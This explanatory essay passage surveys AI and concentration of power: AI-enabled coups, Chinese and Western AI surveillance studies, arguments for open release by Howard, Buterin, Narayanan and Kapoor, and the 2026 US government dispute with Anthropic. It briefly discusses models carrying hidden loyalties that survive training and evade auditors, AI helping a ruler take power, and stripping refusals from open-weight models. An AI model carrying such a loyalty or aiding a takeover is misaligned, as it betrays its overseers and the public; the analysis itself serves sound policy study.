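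Davidson and Hadshar also deny that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Forethought has since compared further options, including a UN-led project and one run by a coalition of countries.

### Whether open release would prevent a coup

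Publishing a model's weights ends exclusive access to that model. Opposition parties and journalists could use the same model to plan a response if a president used it to plan a campaign against the courts. Davidson and colleagues agree that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, and they think most capabilities could be public with negligible risk. For the most dangerous ones, they propose that several government bodies oversee weapons design and that people who protect critical systems get powerful hacking tools first.

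This reasoning differs from Bostrom's because a coup depends on relative strength. A would-be ruler needs an advantage over everyone else and loses part of it when others have the same AI, whereas a terrorist with a pathogen can kill people however many others have it. Wide access can therefore make a coup harder while making terrorism easier, so a person's view of open release will depend partly on which seems more likely.

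But a ruler would keep most other advantages even if models were openly released. Someone with a million times as many chips as another user could run a million times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy think for longer. Davidson and colleagues note that extra computing power raised the score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, as well as keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Downloading a model also doesn't give anyone soldiers or drones, though the model might help them design drones.

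Delay is another limit, because developers use their models internally for months before release, and the best open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by several months. A gap of that size may matter little now, but if Davidson's estimate of progress after automation is right, a model four months old could be as far behind as a three-year-old model is today.

Open weights offer only partial protection against hidden loyalties. More people could examine the model, but they usually would not have the training data that helped auditors in the experiment. If they missed a loyalty that could survive further training, the release would spread it to everyone who built on the model.

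Open weights could make the problem of singular loyalty worse, because a ruler could download a model and train away its refusals, and the developer could not withdraw it. Democracies that want to prevent this would have to control the chips, weapons and institutions that the ruler uses.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that armies and courts adopt new technology slowly, and while they still rely on people, soldiers can refuse to join a coup and judges can rule against it. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious but think that war or competition with a rival power could force them to hurry. They add that a coup would not require a fully automated army, since past coups have often needed only a few battalions.

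"AI-Enabled Coups" argues convincingly that the automated force could be small, but it is less convincing about timing, because nobody knows how quickly an army would trust robots to act alone. Slow adoption by the army gives the least protection against a company that builds its own weapons, and would also leave the government with weaker AI than the company it was trying to control.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin suggested that the US Congress would see the danger and insist on safeguards before automating the army. Davidson agreed that people would raise the alarm but doubted they would close every gap, since a coup could exploit badly written orders, a hidden loyalty or a cyberattack. Somebody might have inserted the loyalty years earlier, and without evidence of it, officials worried about a foreign enemy might dismiss the concern.

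Mass protests and strikes could also defeat a coup. Davidson conceded that if AI had replaced only soldiers, a coup in the United States would still bring the country to a halt. But obedient robots would not share human troops' reluctance to fire on civilians, and a ruler who had also automated the economy could ignore a strike. The danger is therefore greatest once AI can do most jobs, because until then workers would keep much of their power to resist.

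Davidson also found it hard to see how an American president could gain total power quickly by legal means. Amending the constitution takes large majorities in Congress and the approval of most states, and senators serve six-year terms. A president might get around these limits by pressing the courts to accept a new legislature, as happened in Venezuela, or by automating the army carelessly and then using it.

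Automation could even make armies less likely to support a coup. Human soldiers may turn against a government they consider corrupt, whereas developers might be able to build AI that reliably refuses to help anyone overthrow the constitution. Wiblin observed that such a system would be the Leviathan, since it would control the weapons and could refuse anyone's orders. Society would still need a way to change the rules the system enforced. Davidson suggested letting it accept a fundamental change after verifying that a very wide group of people agreed. Whoever designed that check would have great power over the country, so the design would need the same outside scrutiny as the weapons.

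## Government surveillance with AI: what studies have found

The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe are still hypothetical, but police have used simpler AI to watch the public since the 2010s. Researchers have studied which surveillance tools governments bought, how they used them and, in China, whether the tools reduced unrest.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed measurements. The four economists collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They matched these events with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, which include 28,023 contracts between security agencies, such as police departments, and companies that make facial-recognition software.

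The economists found that police buy more of this software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and the area around it) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases in the next three months rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Police might have been planning to buy it anyway because they expected trouble, so the economists repeated the analysis using only unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunder on a day when other parts of China had unrest. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38, but the estimate depends partly on how the computer randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 such divisions was 0.24.

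It is harder to tell whether the software works, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that favours unrest has less effect where police already own more facial recognition. Leaving out the smaller terms, their main estimate is:

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A

Where local police had bought an average amount of facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92. Where they had bought one standard deviation more than average, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no clear difference.

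AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no such effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments. But the estimate is imprecise. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in two of the four main versions and only at a looser 10% level in the others. The economists do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

These results support part of Hammond's argument, since local governments responded to disorder by buying surveillance. But the disorder was mostly political dissent rather than misuse of AI, and the state was already despotic. The study also offers some evidence for the worry that AI will make rulers less dependent on people who could refuse orders. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

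### From police contracts to exports

Police purchases also helped the companies. In the two years after a company won its first security contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest, it released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues call the result an "AI-tocracy", in which AI strengthens a regime whose spending in turn improves the AI.

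The extra benefit of selling to the police in particular is less certain. Companies with police contracts released about 10 more products than companies with contracts from other agencies in the same kind of place, but the gap fell to 4 once the economists adjusted for the size of the company and the contract. They argue that this adjustment removes too much of the gap, because a larger contract is one of the ways the police help a company.

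In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for the technology between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Strong democracies made more than twice as many import deals per country as autocracies and weak democracies did, but they also bought more of other advanced technologies. Relative to those purchases, the less democratic countries bought more surveillance AI, especially from China.

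Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. The technology may not have caused the deterioration, since a government already tightening control may buy surveillance as one of several measures. The data come largely from public announcements, so secret deals are missing. Even so, the pattern fits the possibility Hammond raised, that weaker states could import the capacity to watch their citizens.

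### What newer models have added

Police in China could already trace protesters before they had language models. After the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, they went to the homes of protesters who had covered their faces and had never spoken to an officer, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

Since then, many police departments have announced that they use DeepSeek's models. In February 2025, Hangzhou added one to its "city brain", which combines data from cameras and public services. The prison authority in Fujian province said it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments, and to predict their behaviour. Hikvision's latest cameras let officers search footage by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat, according to a Financial Times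 investigation cited in The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*.

Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and they did not test most of the claims. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that most police applications were still pilots and that officers mainly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. It also cites the political scientist Minxin Pei's 2024 book *The Sentinel State* for the point that local policing still relies heavily on people. AI may have reduced police hiring, but it is far from replacing the police. In censorship, too, software deletes most banned posts within seconds, but companies still advertise for human reviewers who understand the politics. China remains a long way from the scheme Bostrom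 imagined, in which software would interpret everyone's actions all day.

### Six systems, in democracies and autocracies

China is the best-studied case, but other kinds of countries build such systems too. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems in six countries. They chose systems that used AI for surveillance, predictive policing or information control and had enough public documentation in English, and they sought a range of political regimes. They expected the features that make repression easier to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies.

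They divided each system's life into ten stages, from the original idea and its public justification through procurement, design and testing to oversight and current use. They then looked for features that advanced any of six authoritarian practices:

- giving the executive more power to coerce people
- weakening oversight
- keeping safeguards that exist only for show
- monopolising or manipulating information, including through invasive monitoring
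- acting against people before they have done anything
- singling out particular groups, especially minorities

They drew on technical audits, procurement notices, official statements, journalism and human rights investigations, most of which they examined in July and August 2025.

| System | Use | Main problem found | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IJOP, China** | Combines personal data to flag people in Xinjiang to the police | Explicitly targets Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority | Expanding |
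| **Sfera, Russia** | Takes fares on the Moscow metro by recognising faces | Police also use it to find protesters | Expanding |
| **Lavender, Israel** | Suggests people in Gaza as military targets | Staff reportedly approved targets after 20 seconds | Reportedly no longer in use |
| **Facial-recognition vans, UK** | Look for suspects in public places | Operators have wide discretion | Expanding |
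| **Flock, United States** | Reads licence plates | No one is clearly responsible for misuse | Expanding |
| **SlimmeCheck, Netherlands** | Looked for possible fraud in Amsterdam welfare applications | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Ended by the city |

The features did not correspond neatly to regime type. For example, several governments connected police systems to records that people had provided for other reasons. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested former protesters before public holidays, when no new protest had started. A Russian law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services.

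Human checks were often weak too. The Israeli military says analysts check whether each person the Lavender system suggests is a lawful target. Journalists reported that analysts often checked only whether the person was male, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

None of this required very advanced AI. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects medical, location, electricity and phone data, and uses AI to recognise faces, but detentions are based on simple rules rather than a trained model. Restricting the most capable models would therefore do little to stop this kind of repression.

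### Control without a central owner

Sania and colleagues call a system centralised if the executive controls it and it draws on many data sources. IJOP and Sfera are the clearest examples. Few people outside the executive can veto what such a system does, and the executive can easily add more data.

Flock is the most fragmented of the six. The company's cameras are in more than 6,000 American cities, and the data belong to the customers who collect them, including businesses and homeowners' associations. Police can search far beyond their own cameras, and informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws that limit access. Sania and colleagues cite a case in which a Texas officer searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion.

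Officers have to record a reason for each search, but the reason is often too vague for an auditor to check. Flock cannot detect abuse by its users. A city can cancel its own contract, but the rest of the network continues, and no single decision would shut it down.

In Hammond's scenario, neighbourhoods link private cameras in the late 2030s as the state withdraws. But private cameras can instead extend the state's reach, as Flock's do. Having many camera owners protects people from a central authority only if those owners can and do refuse to share what they collect.

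### Does the type of government still matter?

*From Democracies to Autocracies* shows that repressive features exist in democracies, but it cannot show how common they are. Sania and colleagues chose only six systems, which differ greatly in size and purpose. They looked for features that enable repression but not for features that prevent it. They used only English-language material, and most of the systems have published little about their design or testing. The study does not measure how much harm each feature causes, so it gives no reason to think that Flock and IJOP are equally dangerous.

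The cases suggest that institutions still matter a great deal. Outside experts worked with local officials to evaluate only two of the six systems, SlimmeCheck and the British vans, and both were in democracies. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after tests for bias, and officials had evidence that it performed worse than the existing process. In terms of the narrow corridor, society had enough power to stop the state, but this is a modest example because the city had run the tests itself and had little to lose by stopping.

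Democratic restraint also protects some people better than others. Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections, and many of the people SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged were not Dutch citizens.

### The role of open-weight models

Open-weight language models cannot have been essential to China's surveillance state, since police bought most of its cameras and facial recognition before such models existed. Open weights make DeepSeek's models cheap for police to run on their own machines, but the Chinese government could probably get a closed model from a Chinese company on similar terms. Ryan and colleagues found that most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for effective monitoring, so the state is paying for its own models.

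Open weights may matter more to a government with no AI industry, or to a contractor that wants to avoid being noticed. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* reported that the company had banned accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that monitored social media. The operators claimed to send Chinese security services live reports about protests in the West. The tool appeared to run on other companies' models, including a version of Meta's open-weight Llama, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate from China”*. Unlike OpenAI, which could ban the accounts, Meta could not withdraw Llama. Meta did not confirm that the operators had used Llama, and pointed out that many other models were available. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable for a task that so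 many models can do.

A released model can also spread censorship without any government asking for it. Developers in Uganda built a local-language chatbot on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3. It repeats the Chinese government's preferred account of China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Developers can try to train out such biases only once they notice them.

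Open weights can also help a government's critics. The Human Rights Foundation, which also paid for the report by Ryan and colleagues, argues in its *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13* that people under any government can download an open-weight model and run it privately. This would keep a dissident's questions from a company or ministry, but it would not hide anyone from street cameras. None of these studies measures whether open weights have so far helped repressive governments more than their opponents.

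### Safeguards and how far governments use them

Some proposed safeguards are technical. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, recommend three kinds:

- **Privacy protection.** Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is in the data. Federated learning trains a model on several databases without bringing the records together.
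- **Interpretability.** Better methods of explaining a model's decisions would help people to challenge them.
- **Tools for the public.** People could use these to resist automated surveillance, for instance by confusing the software that tries to recognise them.

Barez and colleagues say that public-sector systems almost never come with such safeguards switched on. They add that hardly anyone has measured this, so their claim is an informed impression rather than a count. Some of the methods are still hard to apply to very large models.

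Privacy methods suit an agency that wants statistics, such as how many people use a station, but they suit the police much less, because police searches are meant to identify someone. A government that wants to find protesters would have no reason to adopt them. Of the three approaches, only tools for the public do not need the government's cooperation.

Sania and colleagues put more weight on rules that apply before a system is in use. They want governments to set a standard that a system must meet before any pilot, limit how long agencies keep data and restrict sharing between agencies. They also want developers to build in protections that users cannot skip, since Flock's search log and Lavender's human checks both relied on users to follow the rules. Governments have adopted such measures unevenly. Amsterdam tested its system and acted on the results, while Britain governs facial recognition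 through a patchwork of recommendations and Russia exempts the agencies most likely to abuse the technology.

Exporting countries could also act. In a summary also called *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, written for the American think tank Brookings, the economists argue that governments should regulate this trade as they regulate trade in other products that harm people beyond the buyer and seller. Such rules would cover the largest exporter, China, only if it took part, and the Chinese government is also one of the technology's main customers.

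## The case for spreading AI widely: Howard, Buterin, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Most technical safeguards against AI surveillance work only if the government conducting it agrees to adopt them. Some writers therefore want to make AI, or the means of defending against it, as widely available as possible. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues against licensing developers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that favour defence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want societies to get better at withstanding misuse instead of trying to keep AI scarce.

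### Howard on restricted access

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, criticises "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that governments might license their developers. Many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI or Google.

Howard points out that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen or a computer, will never help anyone do harm. If regulators demand such a guarantee for AI, developers can only keep the weights private and offer the public a restricted service. People inside the company still have the whole model, and can study it, retrain it and use it to build the next one faster than outsiders could.

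Howard expects everyone who wants power to go after this advantage. Criminals could get the weights through bribery or blackmail, and a large company or government could train its own model for about $100 million, the cost of training a leading model in 2023. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the developers or on the licensing board, which Howard thinks could become the most powerful group in the world. The rules would mainly shut out law-abiding people with little money. He fears that the resulting gap in power would end in violence or in the subjection of those without access.

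Howard also argues that licensing would lead to mass surveillance. In 2023 the world's gaming computers had more processing power than its AI systems, and their owners could link them over the internet to train a model. He admits this would be difficult to organise, but a government determined to prevent it would have to monitor personal computers too.

Howard would rather regulate what people do with models. The law would punish misuse, and companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. If criminals could make a pathogen with a desktop DNA printer, governments would secure the printers. Howard admits this would be "a big job" but thinks it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers.

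Howard's case against a licensing board is stronger than his case for open release. He is mainly concerned with a future in which AI becomes enormously powerful. If it doesn't, he thinks licensing would be wasteful but tolerable. But if it does, a released model would make attackers enormously powerful too. Howard replies that most people mean well and that experts could use the same models to find and counter threats. Having many defenders does help when they can search the same software for flaws, but it helps much less against Bostrom's self-spreading pathogen, where one successful attacker is enough.

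Howard also wrote that "we have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. But a model can help an attacker long before it reaches that level. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that by June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, believed nobody could any longer keep AI's powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. This fits Howard's prediction that governments would fail to stop models spreading, but it also means that defenders had about three years to prepare rather than twenty.

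### Buterin on speeding up defence

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) shares Howard's fear of concentrated power. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin worries that similar tools could let 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

Unlike Howard, Buterin takes seriously the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. He also doubts that having many rival AI systems would stop any one of them from dominating, because the strongest might improve itself until no rival could catch up. He learned from Ethereum that decentralisation takes constant work. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only because people deliberately reduced it.

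Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without requiring them to trust a central authority. He adapted the name from "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technology in general.

His political argument is that free institutions do best where defence is easy. He credits Switzerland's mountains, along with good political strategy, for the survival of its decentralised government. Where attack is easy, he expects conflict until the strongest party takes over, which is similar to Hammond's account of how disorder leads to despotism. But Hammond's comparison with Afghanistan shows the limits of this argument, because Afghanistan is also mountainous, and mountains can protect a warlord from a government trying to keep order.

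| Field | Buterin's examples | How they help | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, waste-water testing, open-source vaccines | Slow or detect a disease, whether natural or engineered | Building owners, health agencies, vaccine makers |
| **Computer security** | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs, hardware keys instead of passwords | Block intruders or limit what they can reach | Manufacturers, software companies, anyone running old systems |
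| **Information** | Community Notes, prediction markets (where people bet on future events), automatic scam warnings | Help people judge claims without a central censor | Online platforms and their users |

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a new virus spreading in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and people carry testers that detect the virus. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months.

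Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice and infect 60% fewer others as a result, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters, the average would be 1.92 and the outbreak would keep growing. Stopping it therefore depends on filters that somebody must pay for and install before the virus appears.

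### Liability and a brake on chips

Buterin says the best criticism of his first essay came from people who expect superintelligent AI within a few years, too soon for most of these defences to be ready. So in the 2025 essay he considers what regulation he would support in that case.

He would begin with legal liability, preferably for users, because they decide what to do with a model. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would consider making developers and the companies that host models liable too. He also suggests holding owners responsible if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster. A power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers. But a public hospital with no money to upgrade might face a bill it could not pay, and in a country with weak courts, victims might be unable to collect.

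Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years if he became convinced that liability was not enough. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, would stop running unless three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each provided a signature every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signatories could not switch off one country and spare another.

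This fixes a weakness in the chip controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which would let whoever renews a chip's permission punish a particular buyer. It also makes it harder for governments to exempt their own armies, which is Buterin's main worry about ordinary regulation. But any one of the three bodies could stop industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign. Suppose each body independently missed one weekly signature in 1,000. The three would have to provide 156 signatures a year, so the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. A grace period would reduce this chance, but would also delay a deliberate shutdown in an emergency.

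Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because he expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

Narayanan shares some of Howard's premises. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks from a technology usually come from the people who control it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work.

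Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An attacker trying to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask a model only for a persuasive email, and that request looks much like one from a marketer. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would therefore place the main defences in the systems and organisations that attackers target.

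They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean limiting who can obtain powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. Their practical objection is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Governments and rich organisations can afford the training costs, which keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. To keep AI scarce, governments would need increasingly harsh measures and unprecedented international cooperation.

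They also argue that scarcity creates single points of failure. If thousands of services rely on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a country's safety depends on keeping model weights secret, one leak removes the protection. If only a few companies have full access to the best models, only their researchers can study those models closely.

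Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that capabilities spread quickly. In April Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on general release, comparable to Mythos, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

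Resilience, in their sense, means both making harm less likely when something goes wrong and limiting the damage when it happens. They divide the measures into four groups:

| Aim | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect democracy generally** | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| **Build the capacity to respond** | Technical staff in government, research funding, transparency rules | Still useful |
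| **Prepare for particular dangers** | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| **Spread AI and its oversight** | Open model releases, AI tools for defenders, several regulators instead of one | Could make the AI harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor admit the conflict in the last row. They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. Relying on being able to change course is a weakness in their case for open weights, because a government can stop funding a programme but cannot take back a released model.

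Their treatment of bioweapons is also too quick. They argue that terrorists can already find information online, so governments should rely on the same defences as before, such as controlling dangerous materials. Those defences would still help, but they might no longer be enough if AI enabled ten times as many people to attempt an attack.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes the comparison with earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* but accepts that the latter's policy conclusions may be right, since slowing defenders down would be especially dangerous if AI is unusual. It also argues that the West should keep control over AI's direction, which is hard to reconcile with Buterin's aim of limiting central power.

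### Who would pay for defence?

Howard does not explain who would pay to secure every DNA printer. He wants policymaking bodies to build their expertise so they don't have to defer to industry, but most of his essay is about what governments should avoid doing.

Buterin has thought much more about funding. He recognises that an open-source vaccine or a free security tool may benefit everyone without earning enough to support its makers. One remedy he helped develop is quadratic funding, which tops up donations from a matching fund. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, which favours projects with many supporters. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets 100², or $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets only $100.

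Buterin concedes that this can become a popularity contest, in which little-known software that many other programs depend on gets nothing. In his newer method, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time, and AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others. Both methods divide money that somebody else has already provided.

Some of the money has come from Buterin, who recently committed about $40 million for secure hardware and related research, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. That is about half a cent for each person in the world. Private donors can pay to invent a better air filter, but installing one in every school takes a government or a very large number of building owners.

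Narayanan and Kapoor address this problem most directly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They write that decades of extra procedures and veto points have weakened state capacity in the United States. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and schools, hospitals and small businesses to act on warnings. But a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, which is one reason governments find restrictions tempting.

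They conclude that the government should become better at ordinary policymaking. That is sensible advice for the United States but offers little to a state that cannot pay its police. A foreign developer's decision to withhold a dangerous model gives such a state some protection at no cost, although the protection may last only months.

Cheap, open designs could still help weak states. Buterin's vaccine plan, for example, relies on equipment found in ordinary medical facilities, so a country would not need to wait for a foreign manufacturer, though it would still need clinics, trained staff and public trust.

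### When defence takes years and attack takes days

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption will be slow. This is reassuring for people worried about their jobs, but slow adoption makes the security problem worse. As they acknowledge in their reply to Thompson, an attacker can use a new model without first reorganising an institution. A hospital often has to reorganise first, so slow adoption holds back defenders more than attackers.

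They think defenders can still win, and point to the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and software makers adopted them as standard defensive tools. The transition was painful at first, when 15-year-olds could take major websites offline. These programs are a better parallel for AI than encryption, which they also discuss, because they help attackers as well as defenders. But the evidence comes mainly from software whose makers can send fixes to millions of users at once.

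The table uses invented figures to show why the speed of repair matters. It gives the number of days between when attackers can exploit a flaw and when the owner has repaired it.

| Owner and time to repair | Attackers need 60 days | AI cuts this to 2 days | 2 days, but defenders get the AI 180 days earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Browser maker, 7 days** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Hospital, 200 days** | 140 | 198 | 18 |
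| **Power company, 3 years** | 1,035 | 1,093 | 913 |

Narayanan and Kapoor say that nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months. In this example, a six-month delay would remove about 90% of the hospital's exposure, so a short delay can be very valuable. But the hospital benefits only if it has the new model during those months and enough staff to repair the flaws the model finds. Neither the delay nor open release would help the power company much, because its main problem is that it makes repairs slowly. New models would also keep finding new flaws, so permanently faster repair is worth more than any single delay.

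Anthropic tried to use such a head start with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to selected organisations to secure their software. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient, since many schools, hospitals and small agencies remain poorly defended. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that focusing on restricting models may divert money and political attention from repairing infrastructure. A government can do both, but the objection is serious where officials treat restriction as the solution.

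To defend against pathogens, a government could fairly soon require DNA suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences, but cleaning the air in most buildings could take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor favour checking DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences. None of this requires a government to control AI models, but suppliers must obey the rules and inspectors must check that they do, because a pathogen made where nobody checks could still spread everywhere.

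### What they have said since the models of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more worried without changing their main conclusion. In 2025 they wrote that automated flaw-finding tended to favour defenders. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan describes preparations for catastrophic risk as "on track". In the 2026 reply, he and Kapoor accept that AI might temporarily give attackers the advantage and that restricting advanced models might help in the short run.

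In the reply, they also explain which government actions they most object to. They call an intervention extraordinary if it comes before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification they want. They regard voluntary tests before release and export controls on chips as fairly modest, but they still oppose licensing developers and banning open weights.

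The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also fears concentrated power, but he draws the opposite conclusion about open models. He told Fortune (2026) that open models could eventually be more dangerous than closed systems like Mythos, because users can remove their safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that such safeguards are fragile, but they conclude that everything an attacker might target should be strengthened.

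Buterin has also kept his general view. In March 2026 he warned that large political campaigns to control AI could produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", and said that training models to refuse dangerous requests is a weak defence. According to Bankless, he argued in May that AI could make formal verification one of the most important tools for defenders. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software does what its makers intend.

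By October, however, Buterin was endorsing a limit on an open model, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. The Chinese company Moonshot had left advanced hacking skills out of the training data for Kimi 3.1. Buterin said the world needed as much time as possible to repair old code before the most powerful attacks arrived. He also thinks it much less harmful to restrict what a model can do than who may use it, because restricting users could make access depend on credentials and nationality.

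This is consistent with his criticism of refusals, since users can train away a refusal more easily than they can add a skill the model never learned. But he differs here from Narayanan and Kapoor, who count removing skills that have both harmful and beneficial uses as a form of nonproliferation. They argue that removing these skills also takes them from defenders, while determined attackers can train their own models. Moonshot's choice gives all of Kimi's users the same access, but a hospital that relies on Kimi would be worse at finding its own security flaws than a company with a more capable closed model.

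In late 2026 Buterin again warned of the danger of a single winner. The writer Scott Alexander had discussed a "Plan C", in which a developer thought to be safe would try to gain a decisive lead in AI. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports Buterin's objection that such a race would centralise decisions and deepen mistrust, even among developers that care about safety. He proposed wider access to open-weight models, stronger defences across society and splitting a model's weights among several holders. No holder could then run the model alone, but this protection would end if the holders colluded or someone published the complete set.

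## The US government's two actions against Anthropic in 2026

Whoever decides who may use a closed model holds a good deal of authority. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic clashed twice over this authority. First, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for purposes Anthropic had ruled out. Then the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using its two strongest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

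### What the Pentagon asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for Claude Gov, the military's version, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would attack people without a human decision.

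The policy was only a contract term. Once Claude runs on a military system, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. In these respects, a closed model on a military network is like an open-weight model that someone has downloaded.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also said that existing law was not written to address the new kinds of surveillance that AI made possible. For example, American agencies can already buy many people's location records from data brokers, and AI could turn those records into a detailed account of someone's life.

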